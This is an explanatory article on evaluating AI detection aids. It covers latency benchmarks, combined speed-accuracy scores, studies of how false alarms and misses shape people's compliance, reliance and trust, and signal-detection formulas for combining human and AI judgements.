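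A busy server can make an AI miss deadlines it easily meets in a quiet test. Barazandeh and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and compared bursts of 8 requests with bursts of 56. With the larger bursts, the server produced three times as much text per second, but the share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Someone who looked only at total output would have thought the system was working better. This is a harsh test, because requests in normal use rarely arrive all at once.

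### When the right answer keeps changing

Some systems keep applying the AI's latest answer until a new one arrives. For example, a call recorder has to pause while a customer reads out card details and then resume. If the right decision changes every 10 seconds and the AI always takes 2 seconds to give it, the system does the right thing 80% of the time, even though every answer is correct for the information the AI had received.

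*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) scores AIs by the share of time that a correct decision is in force, averaged over simulations in which new information arrives every 0.5 to 8 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was correct on 99.9% of decisions when time did not count, but it had a correct decision in force only 49.5% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that answers in about 0.23 seconds, was correct on 62.4% of decisions when time did not count and had a correct decision in force 58.5% of the time.

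The method also separates the causes of error. Astra's answers had been right but were out of date 47.4% of the time, whereas Jev's were wrong about the current situation 35.1% of the time. Astra's developers would therefore gain most from making it faster, and Jev's from improving its judgment. When new information came only every 8 seconds, Astra scored 87.5%, the highest of the six main settings tested.

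A system can sometimes use a quick answer until a slower one arrives. The best combination Lin and Wang tested, in which Astra corrected a fast model from Perplexity, scored 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone. They calculated the combined score from separate recordings, so it does not include any delay from running both models together. The slower model can make the result worse if it replaces a newer answer with an older one.

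### Scores that combine time and accuracy

The inverse efficiency score, which psychologists have used since the 1980s, combines speed and accuracy in a single number that can be used to rank AIs. It divides the mean response time for correct answers by the proportion of answers that are correct, so lower is better. An AI that is 85% correct in 1.6 seconds scores 1.6/0.85, or 1.88. One that is 95% correct in 2.0 seconds scores 2.0/0.95, or 2.11. The first AI gets the better score, although it makes three times as many errors.

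The inverse efficiency score divides response time by the proportion of correct responses, so a large difference in errors can change the score only slightly. Tripling the error rate from 5% to 15% raises the score by 12%, which a 20% saving in time more than offsets. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found in experimental data that the score mainly reflected response time. Vandierendonck reports that Townsend and Ashby, the psychologists who introduced the score, warned against using it when people may be trading accuracy for speed.

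There are several alternatives:

| Score | Formula | 85% in 1.6 s | 95% in 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency (lower is better) | Time ÷ proportion correct | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| Rate-correct score (higher is better) | Proportion correct ÷ time | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| LISAS (lower is better) | Time + error rate × (spread of times ÷ spread of errors) | 1.85 | 2.08 |
| Balanced integration score (higher is better) | Standardised proportion correct − standardised time | 0 | 0 |

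The LISAS figures use an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 seconds for response times. With the same means but a standard deviation above 1.2 seconds, the more accurate AI would have the better LISAS score. A longer tail of slow answers could therefore change the ranking by making errors count for more.

The balanced integration score is an AI's standardised accuracy minus its standardised response time. If only two AIs are compared and one is faster but less accurate, they always tie. When a third AI is added, its accuracy and speed can determine which of the first two scores higher. Suppose one AI is 95% correct and a faster one is 85% correct. If the third is 60% correct in 1.8 seconds, the 85% AI scores higher, by 1.56 to −0.21. If the third is 90% correct in 6 seconds, the 95% AI scores higher, by 1.83 to −0.42. Vandierendonck criticises the score for depending on the sample in this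 way.

Researchers also disagree about whether the balanced score ignores differences in caution and keeps differences in ability, as its developers intended. Vandierendonck simulated people with different degrees of caution and found that caution affected all the combined scores in most of the simulations. The developers replied that a programming error had put the times of wrong answers into the calculation. In their own simulations, changing only caution had very little effect on the score.

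Even if the developers are right, a score that ignores caution is a poor guide to choosing an AI. An experimenter studying memory may want to remove the effect of a participant hurrying, but a team has to deal with the errors an AI makes by answering too quickly. All four scores also use the overall proportion of correct answers, so when targets are rare they can favour an AI that instantly answers "no target" every time.

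A team that needs one number to compare AIs can decide how many seconds avoiding an error is worth. The slower AI takes 0.4 seconds longer per case and makes 10 fewer errors per 100 cases, so it takes 4 extra seconds for each error it avoids. It is better if avoiding an average error is worth more than that, which is probably true in most detection work.

### Checking time and the speed of the team

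At two minutes per alarm, a person needs 19.5 hours to check the 585 alarms in the running example, or 13 minutes for each of the 90 hits. A faster AI would not shorten this checking time. The checking time per hit is the time per alarm divided by the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true), so it depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold (c) | Alarms | Checking time | Checking time per hit |
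|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 136 | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.18 (as tested) | 585 | 19.5 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0 (halfway) | 803 | 26.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| −1 (loose) | 3,283 | 109 hours | 66 minutes |

These averages understate the time needed to find a few more targets. Moving the threshold from 0.18 to 0 adds about three hits and 7.3 hours of checking, or about two and a half hours for each extra hit. That may still be worthwhile if the target is a tumour. Checking all 10,000 cases at two minutes each would take 333 hours.

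Alarms may also have to wait for someone to look at them. If all 585 come in overnight, one person can check 240 of them in an eight-hour shift. If the person checks them in the order they arrived, those 240 would include about 37 of the 90 hits on average. Starting with the cases the AI scored highest would raise that to about 78, assuming the scores follow the normal curves used earlier. Sorting the alarms by score would improve the team's response time far more than a faster AI would. People may also react more slowly if many earlier alarms were false.

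To find out whether an AI saves time, an evaluator has to time people with and without it. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which describes an AI that drafts reports on CT scans, radiologists estimated that they spent an average of 26.25 minutes on a scan and its report without the AI and 13.13 minutes with it. A shorter time is a benefit only if the reports are as accurate.

The AI's speed matters more when the person has to wait for it at every step. Lin and Wang cite an experiment on step-by-step guidance in which people worked 12% slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds and 26% slower when they lagged by 3 seconds. Speed also matters in trading and fast video games, where a good answer can lose its value almost immediately. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* that faster but lower-quality answers could improve results in both.

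### How waiting affects people's opinion of an AI

Users do not always prefer the fastest answers. Tan and colleagues had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting to answer. Everyone used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each person experienced only one delay. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful after 2 seconds than after 9 (6.19 against 6.44), but usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between 2 and 20 seconds.

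Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The longer wait seems to have improved people's opinion of the answers, but it had no significant effect on their trust in those answers, their reported workload or the number of prompts they sent.

Maslych and colleagues found the opposite in spoken conversation. In virtual reality, 54 people talked to nine characters, such as a shop assistant and a hotel receptionist, that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When a character waited in silence, people found it less engaging and less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5, and were less willing to talk to it again. Afterwards, 57% chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 61% chose one with the longest as their least favourite. Having the character say something like "hmm, one moment" made the wait seem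 shorter but did not significantly improve the other ratings.

The difference in task probably explains much of this. In conversation, people usually reply within about a second, so a silence of several seconds feels awkward. Someone who has asked a chatbot to improve a letter has less reason to expect an immediate answer and can reread the instructions while waiting. Study design may also have contributed, because Maslych's participants experienced all three delays and could compare them, whereas Tan and colleagues' participants could not.

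Neither experiment is a good guide to how quickly an AI should raise an alarm, because the participants faced no deadline and no consequences for being late. Tan and colleagues suggest that designers of writing assistants might deliberately delay the assistants' answers, but warn that even small artificial delays could be risky in healthcare and other urgent work. For the security analyst with 280 seconds of warning, a 9-second pause to make the alarm seem more thoughtful would reduce the warning to 271 seconds.

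## How people respond to an AI that misses and one that raises false alarms

How quickly the security analyst opens an alarm also depends on how many earlier alarms were false. People who have had many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, after a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. People who know that an AI misses targets may stop relying on it to flag every target and spend time checking the cases it did not flag.

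### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, of Ben-Gurion University, gave these two responses separate names in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance is the tendency to act when the AI raises an alarm, and reliance is the tendency to hold back when it is silent. An analyst complies by dropping other work to open each alarm, and relies on the AI by doing other work, without looking at the logs, until an alarm sounds.

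Meyer argued that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. Once an alarm has sounded, it doesn't matter how often the AI's silences are wrong, because the AI was not silent in this case.

Misses lower the PPV slightly because they leave fewer true alarms. If the example AI missed 20 targets instead of 10, its PPV would fall from 15.4% to 13.9%. For most purposes, though, Meyer predicts that false alarms will reduce compliance and misses will reduce reliance.

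Researchers can measure compliance by how often or how quickly people respond to alarms. Reliance is harder to observe, because a person who relies on the AI does nothing about the cases it doesn't flag. Researchers therefore often give people a second task and check whether they do worse on it while the AI raises no alarm. Worse performance suggests that they are watching for misses.

### A test with one kind of error at a time

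*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report followed by a journal article in 2007, tested Meyer's prediction on 32 students. The students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value in their heads and press a key if it left a safe range, such as 800 either side of 5,500. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

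One group had no aid. The other three heard a voice alarm, and the experimenters told each group whether the alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Aid's misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Aid's false alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Aid's correct rejections | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
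| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' d′ with the aid | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report it after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. Misses affected the students much as Meyer predicted. The students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as quickly as to the perfect aid's, but they controlled the joystick less well because they were also watching the gauge.

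False alarms affected both how students responded to alarms and how they behaved while the aid was silent. Students with the false-alarm aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They also controlled the ball worse while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure and so they had no need to watch the gauge. Tracking error before any failure or alarm averaged 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss aid. It was apparently 98 with the perfect aid and 131 with no aid, although the report's text seems to have swapped these two figures.

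Dixon and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, but their t-tests can be converted into Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations (unrelated to d′). Compared with the perfect aid, the false-alarm aid had an effect of about 1.8 on response time after true alarms and 1.9 on tracking during silent trials without a failure. These effects are very large, but each group had only eight students, so the 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.6 to 2.9. The false-alarm aid was also worse than the miss aid for detecting failures (1.6) and response time (1.4). The difference in tracking between these two aids was 0.7 and not statistically significant.

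The students caught 95% of the failures that the miss aid did not flag. Their compliance with the false-alarm aid was low, and they checked the gauge and took longer to respond, but they still wrongly reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms.

One possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and make people think the whole system is unreliable. Another is that the alarms were distracting. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss aid in only 8, so the aids differed in how often they sounded as well as in the kind of error they made. Students who expected an alarm on almost every trial may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for it. Dixon and colleagues consider this less likely because these students were slower to decide once the alarm sounded.

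### What pilots looked at

Eye tracking can measure both tendencies more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One imperfect aid made three false alarms and one miss, while the other made three misses and one false alarm.

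| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Time spent looking at the ground image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but did not detect more failures. Pilots whose aid mostly raised false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, almost as long as pilots with no aid took after a failure. They then checked for about another seven seconds before responding.

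Three false alarms were enough to cause this delay, even though about three-quarters of that aid's alarms were true. But the delay occurred while pilots were busy inspecting a target. When they were less busy, every group detected all the failures, and pilots with either imperfect aid responded within 3.4 seconds on average. With only ten failures per pilot, the percentages are uncertain.

### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

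Each imperfect aid in Dixon's experiment made only one kind of error, which is unusual in practice. Wiczorek and colleagues tested cues that could be wrong either way, using a task in which students searched blurred grids of digits for the number 3. They kept the red cues right 90% of the time and made the green cues right 75% or 95% of the time. For two other groups, they kept the green cues at 90% and varied the accuracy of the red ones.

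They measured how much each cue shifted the student's own threshold (c) from its value in trials without cues. A student who complies needs less evidence to report a 3 after a red cue, and one who relies needs more evidence after a green cue. The unaided students had a d′ of about 1. If penalties are equal and half the grids contain a 3, such a student should ideally lower c by about 2.2 after a red cue that is right 90% of the time, and raise it by the same amount after an equally accurate green cue. This assumes that the student's errors are independent of the cue's.

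The accuracy of the green cues made no detectable difference to compliance, but the accuracy of the red cues affected reliance. When the red cues were right only 75% of the time, the students did not rely on the green cues at all, even though they were right 90% of the time.

In the journal version, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler report the same asymmetry in response times but not in the students' subjective estimates. They conclude that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

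The idea that false alarms are more noticeable than misses doesn't easily explain this result, because the students saw a red or green cue every time and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing misses, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them check even when it raises no alarm. The evidence that misses leave compliance unchanged is weaker, because it comes from a comparison of 30 students that found no significant difference.

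A larger experiment found that the two tendencies affected each other less. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) tested five versions of an aid with 25 people each. Participants tracked a target and looked for threats in images, and they learned from feedback how well the aid was doing. Their responses to alarms depended on the PPV and their responses to silences on the NPV, independently of each other, as Meyer's theory says they should. False alarms can therefore reduce reliance, but don't always.

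### Swapping misses for false alarms in a cockpit

The cockpit study by Wickens and Colcombe is more favourable to false alarms. Its first experiment used an alert with 10 misses and 10 false alarms. For the second, with 12 new student pilots, the experimenters lowered the alert's threshold, which resulted in 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Both alerts were right 75% of the time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
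|---|---|---|
| Alert's misses | 10 | 4 |
| Alert's false alarms | 10 | 16 |
| PPV | 78% | 72% |
| NPV | 71% | 82% |
| Pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots' tracking error was about 11% lower in the second experiment. This fits Meyer's theory, because a higher NPV should let pilots spend less time watching the traffic display. (The pilots' figures also include sessions with a three-level alert that could signal "maybe".)

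The evidence on compliance is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that compliance fell, but the pilots' overall response time did not differ significantly between the experiments. Pilots responded more slowly with more false alarms only when the joystick task was easy and, less certainly, when the alert had three levels. In the separate analysis of response times after the simple alert's hits, compliance rose.

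The improvement in the pilots' d′ for detecting conflicts, from 1.89 to 3.38, is surprisingly large. The second alert's own d′ was only slightly higher than the first's (1.54 against 1.33), which could hardly explain it. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, which made them easier to judge, but they acknowledge that the improvement remains partly unexplained. Slower responses can't explain much if the pilots were not slower overall. Because each experiment used a different group of 12 pilots, some of the difference may have come from the pilots rather than the alerts.

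The results are still compatible with Dixon's. In the cockpit, 72% of the second alert's alarms were true, compared with 56% for Dixon's false-alarm aid. The second alert also missed fewer conflicts, which gave the pilots some benefit in return for the extra false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems where less than half of the alarms are true.

### The 70% break-even figure

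In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, which Schuler summarises, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be before it is worth using. They fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability across 35 comparisons between people with an aid and people without one. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability, and below that people generally did worse with the aid than without it.

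Dixon's experiment fits this figure fairly well. Students with a 60% reliable aid were significantly worse at detecting failures than unaided students if the aid gave false alarms, and no better than them if it missed failures.

But reliability explained only 41% of the variation between the results in the synthesis, so 70% is at best a rough average. The break-even point should also depend on how well people do without help. An aid that is right 75% of the time could help someone who is right 55% of the time alone, but would do little for someone who is right 95% of the time.

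The 70% threshold is especially misleading when targets are rare. Reliability here usually means accuracy, so even a detector that never raises an alarm would meet the threshold.

A later meta-analysis by Schuler separates alarms from silences. It covers 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. When PPV was 10 percentage points higher, people followed about 7 percentage points more of the alarms without checking them. When NPV was 10 points higher, they accepted about 9 points more of the silences without checking. The difference between these two slopes was not statistically significant, so the meta-analysis does not show that people are more sensitive to one kind of error than the other.

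As the AI's positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) rose, people switched from mostly checking its answers to mostly accepting them. The switch came at a PPV of about 70% and an NPV of about 60%. Schuler notes that this is close to the earlier figure and suggests that people choose sensibly when to check.

I would not treat the match as confirmation.

The 2007 synthesis measured whether people performed better with an aid. Schuler measured how people behaved, which doesn't by itself show whether they performed better, because they can check too much or too little. The horizontal scales also differ, since one is overall reliability and the others are predictive values. The data on checking after alarms came from only three articles, and the data on checking when the aid was silent came from only two.

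Averages can also hide what individuals do. Suppose 70% of alarms are true, and people on average follow 70% of all alarms. Each person might follow a random 70% of alarms and be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Or 70% of people might follow every alarm and be right 70% of the time, while the other 30% ignore every alarm.

### When people can check the alarms

Whether people start ignoring an AI that raises many false alarms depends heavily on whether they can check its alarms. Schuler describes four experiments from 2014 by Manzey and colleagues, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. The experimenters kept the alarm system's discrimination and threshold the same but varied how common faults were, so that the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) ranged from 10% to 90%.

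When people could not check the alarms, most of them adopted an all-or-nothing strategy. Some ignored at least 90% of alarms, but only when half or fewer of the alarms were correct (a PPV of 50% or lower). When people could look at the underlying evidence, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. A heavier workload on the second task made them ignore alarms again.

Of the experiments here, these are the most relevant to the example AI, whose PPV is 15%. They suggest that a radiologist who can open the scan will probably check many of the AI's alarms, while a busy operator who cannot see the evidence may well ignore nearly all of them.

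### False alarms that people can understand

Two systems with the same PPV can have opposite effects on compliance. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator with one of three collision warning systems or none. Two systems gave 17 warnings each, of which 5 (29%) came before an event that required the driver to act. One of these systems gave the remaining 12 warnings at random, while the other gave them when something visible happened that turned out to be harmless, such as another car parking.

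| | Accurate system | Understandable unnecessary warnings | Random false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 5 of 5 | 5 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Drivers who had received random false alarms trusted the system less. In most of the dangerous events, they slowed down less than drivers with the accurate system and were more likely to swerve. Drivers who had received understandable warnings braked more often than any other group. In a final emergency that developed very quickly, the groups did not differ significantly.

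These two systems would get identical scores in an outcome table that counts only real dangers. Lees and Lee argue that an understandable warning helps drivers learn how the system works. They also caution that drivers might find such warnings annoying over a longer period, which a 27-minute drive could not show.

People's trust in an AI may depend as much on how obvious its errors are as on their type. Müller cites a 2006 experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which misses and false alarms on easy cases reduced trust by similar amounts. If an AI misses something anyone could see, people have good reason to doubt it on harder cases too.

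Errors that people can't recognise may have little effect on trust. In a 2023 experiment, 50 participants looked for underwater mines in sonar images with advice from an automated aid and a supposed human teammate. The aid was wrong in about 31% of trials. For one group, it gave false alarms in 25% of trials and missed mines in 5.6%, and for the other group these figures were reversed. Trust in the aid fell over time in both groups, but the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on it.

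The participants received no feedback during the main test, so they could not be sure which alarms were false. The false-alarm rate did seem to affect how they saw the human teammate and themselves. When the aid raised fewer false alarms and missed more mines, they trusted the teammate more and became more confident in themselves, perhaps because they found mines that the aid had apparently missed.

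Telling people about an aid's errors can also change how they respond. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people search for mines with an aid set to a lower or higher false-alarm rate. When people were not told the rate, it affected their own threshold for reporting a mine. Those who were told trusted the aid more and had a more consistent threshold.

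The 2023 result concerns trust, which can differ considerably from compliance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment with automated advice, people's trust ratings correlated with their compliance at 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. An evaluator who wants to know whether people will act on alarms should record what they do, as well as asking how much they trust the AI.

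### Whether false alarms are worse than misses

Published summaries disagree on whether misses or false alarms reduce trust more. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of an AI that recognises pills, cites research that false alarms usually reduce trust less than misses, the opposite of what Dixon's results would suggest. In a pharmacy, a false alarm causes a short delay, while a miss could result in a patient getting the wrong drug.

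Whether people seem more sensitive to misses or to false alarms can also depend on the scale used to measure the AI's reliability. Schuler describes a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in which people seemed much more sensitive to misses. Lowering the PPV from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by about 25%, while lowering the NPV only from 98% to 93% reduced unchecked reliance by the same amount. But both changes cut the odds that the AI was right by a factor of nearly four. The odds that an alarm was true fell from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and the odds that a silence was correct fell from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1. People may therefore have been about equally sensitive to misses and false alarms.

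Dixon's experiment compared equal numbers of misses and false alarms. This is a fair way to study psychology, but it is a poor guide to setting a threshold because avoiding one miss can require many false alarms when targets are rare. For instance, lowering the example AI's threshold from 0.18 to 0 would reduce its PPV from 15% to about 12%, and people might then ignore some true alarms they would otherwise have acted on. The cockpit result, where six false alarms replaced six misses, cannot show whether avoiding one miss is worth many false alarms.

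Most of these experiments also used simulated aids that made scripted errors. In a recent example, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who studied earthquake damage), 18 students searched images of baggage with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. In interviews, those with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every bag it marked as safe, whereas those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice.

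This fits the idea that errors reduce reliance, but the less accurate aid produced both more misses and more false alarms, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot test the 70% break-even figure, because nobody searched without the aid. There were only six students at each level of accuracy.

A real AI may miss faint or unusual targets that people also tend to overlook. If nobody tells people about these misses, they won't know how often the AI misses targets and may keep relying on it when it raises no alarm. Experiments that announce each error, or tell people in advance which kind of error to expect, could therefore overestimate how much misses reduce reliance in everyday use.

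## How the AI's rates combine with human judgement

A person working with an AI usually needs less evidence to report a target when the AI has raised an alarm, and more when it hasn't. The team's results therefore depend on the AI's hit and false-alarm rates and on the person's own hit and false-alarm rates with and without an alarm.

### The team's hit rate and false-alarm rate

A team can find a target in two ways. Either the AI raises an alarm and the person confirms it, or the AI misses the target and the person finds it anyway. The team's hit rate adds the chances of the two, and its false-alarm rate works the same way:

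H(team) = H(AI) × H(person given alarm) + [1 − H(AI)] × H(person given silence)

FA(team) = FA(AI) × FA(person given alarm) + [1 − FA(AI)] × FA(person given silence)

Suppose a radiologist works with the example AI. Alone, the radiologist would find 80% of targets and wrongly report 10% of harmless cases, a d′ of 2.12. After an alarm, the radiologist loosens the threshold and reports 95% of targets and 32% of harmless cases. When there is no alarm, the radiologist tightens it and reports 50% of targets and 1.7% of harmless cases.

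| | AI's answer | Cases | Radiologist reports a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | Alarm | 90 | 85.5 |
| Target present | Silence | 10 | 5 |
| Target absent | Alarm | 495 | 157 |
| Target absent | Silence | 9,405 | 159 |

The team makes 90.5 hits and about 315 false alarms, compared with 90 and 495 for the AI alone, and its d′ is 3.17. The radiologist rarely reports a target in the target-free cases that the AI didn't flag, but there are 9,405 of them, so they produce half of the team's false alarms. If the radiologist read only the flagged cases, the team would lose 5 hits and avoid 159 false alarms, and the radiologist would read 9,415 fewer cases.

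The best thresholds depend on the AI's predictive values. The odds against a target are 5.5 to 1 after an alarm and 940 to 1 when there is no alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, this radiologist should use a threshold (c) of −1.04 after an alarm and 1.38 without one. The team would then make about 92 hits and 312 false alarms. In the example, the radiologist moved the threshold in the right direction in both cases, but only to −0.58 and 1.06.

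The two formulas hold whenever the evaluator has measured the person's rates after alarms and after silences. This example instead uses rates calculated from the radiologist's unaided d′, which assumes that the radiologist and the AI make independent errors.

### Simple rules for combining two answers

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with seven ways of combining a person's judgement with an aid's. The two-threshold method above is one of them, and Robinson and Sorkin proposed it in 1985. Other rules need only the two separate answers:

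- Defer to the better member. The team's d′ is then whichever of the two is higher.
- Report a target if either member does. H(team) = 1 − [1 − H(person)] × [1 − H(AI)], and the false-alarm rate has the same form.
- Report a target only if both members do. The team's rates are the products of the members' rates.
- Toss a coin when the members disagree. The team's rates are the averages of the members' rates.

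A team can do better by combining the strength of each member's evidence as well as their answers. Suppose each member's evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is higher by d′ when a target is present. If the team adds the two amounts of evidence with weights w₁ and w₂, the means of the sum are w₁d′₁ + w₂d′₂ apart and its standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio of these is largest when each weight is proportional to that member's d′, which gives:

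d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(AI)²)

If a team weights the person and the AI equally, its d′ is [d′(person) + d′(AI)]/√2. For the radiologist and the example AI, the best weights give a d′ of 3.62 and equal weights give 3.57, so a team doesn't need to get the weights exactly right.

| Rule | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | 990 | 2.12 |
| AI alone (the better member) | 90 | 495 | 2.93 |
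| Coin toss on disagreement | 85 | 743 | 2.48 |
| Report if either does | 98 | 1,436 | 3.11 |
| Report only if both do | 72 | 50 | 3.16 |
| Two thresholds, as above | 90.5 | 315 | 3.17 |
| Best weights, at the AI's hit rate | 90 | 97 | 3.62 |

A rule with a higher d′ can still be a worse choice. The "either" rule has a higher d′ than the AI alone, but it also makes the team's threshold much looser. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the "either" rule's weighted errors total 1,536, compared with 995 for the AI alone. The "both" rule's total is 1,450 because it misses 28 targets.

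Using the best weights also requires more than the other rules do, because the AI has to report its score and the person has to judge the strength of their own evidence on a comparable scale.

### What people did with a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested people against these rules in three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 recruits from an Australian university. Participants decided whether a square of random dots was mostly orange or blue. On average, 52% of the dots were the dominant colour. The experimenters treated orange as the target. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, which had a d′ of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The experimenters told participants how accurate the aid was, showed its answer before each image, and showed after each trial whether the participant had been right.

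| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aid showed | Colour and strength of evidence | Colour only | Colour and strength of evidence |
| Points for right and wrong answers | No | No | Yes |
| Hit rate, alone → aided | 82% → 90% | 83% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| False-alarm rate, alone → aided | 14% → 10% | 13% → 8% | 14% → 10% |
| Gain in d′ | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

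The aid helped people, but they still made about 10 errors per 100 images. They would have made only about 7 by copying the aid every time.

The coin-toss rule assumes that people settle each disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin, so it predicts their aided rates by averaging their own rates with the aid's. In the first experiment, people working alone had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, while the aid's rates were 93.3% and 6.7%. The averages are 87.7% and 10.3%, which give a d′ of 2.42. People's actual aided rates were 90% and 10%, which give a d′ of 2.56, slightly better than the rule predicts.

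Bartlett and McCarley made these comparisons for each participant separately, so their figures differ a little from ones based on group averages. This table shows their results for the three experiments combined.

| Rule | Predicted d′ minus people's actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.92 |
| Best thresholds after each answer | 0.69 |
| Report if either does | 0.46 |
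| Defer to the better member | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Coin toss on disagreement | −0.27 |

The rule that matched most closely was to follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, the same percentage as its accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use this rule to predict roughly how well people will do with an aid. But people were probably not following the rule, because their thresholds moved much less than it implies. Their average threshold was −0.54 after the aid answered "orange" and 0.60 after it answered "blue". The best values were −1.19 and 1.19, so people moved their thresholds only about half as far as they should have.

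Two explanations fitted the data about equally well. People may have adjusted their thresholds too little, or each person may have followed the aid in some fixed share of disagreements, with the share varying widely between people. Under the first explanation, people would overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence was strong, but under the second they would do so equally often however strong or weak that evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first explanation, partly because it doesn't require people to differ so much.

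The images were simple, half the task was easy to learn from feedback, and nobody faced consequences for an error, so the exact gain of 0.5 may not apply to other work. The result is still a reason not to assume that a person who checks a good AI will improve on it.

### When the person and the AI make the same errors

The rules so far assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. In practice, a faint tumour is hard for both to see, and both may mistake a harmless shadow for a tumour.

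If the radiologist misses 20% of targets regardless of whether the AI finds them, they will miss about 2 of the 10 targets the AI misses, and the "either" rule finds 98 in total. If they miss half of those 10, the rule finds 95. If they miss all 10, it finds 90, the same as the AI alone. If they also make every false alarm that the AI makes, the rule produces 90 hits and 990 false alarms, which is worse than the AI alone.

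For teams that weight their evidence, the size of the loss depends on the correlation (ρ) between the random part of the person's evidence and the random part of the AI's. With the best weights, the team's discrimination is:

d′(team)² = [d′(person)² + d′(AI)² − 2ρ × d′(person) × d′(AI)] / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Team's d′ | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 3.20 | 0.28 |
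| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 2.93 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the gain. The gain disappears when the correlation equals the radiologist's d′ divided by the AI's (2.12/2.93, or about 0.72). Above that point the formula predicts a gain again, but only because it gives the radiologist's evidence a negative weight to cancel the AI's noise, which a team would probably not do in practice.

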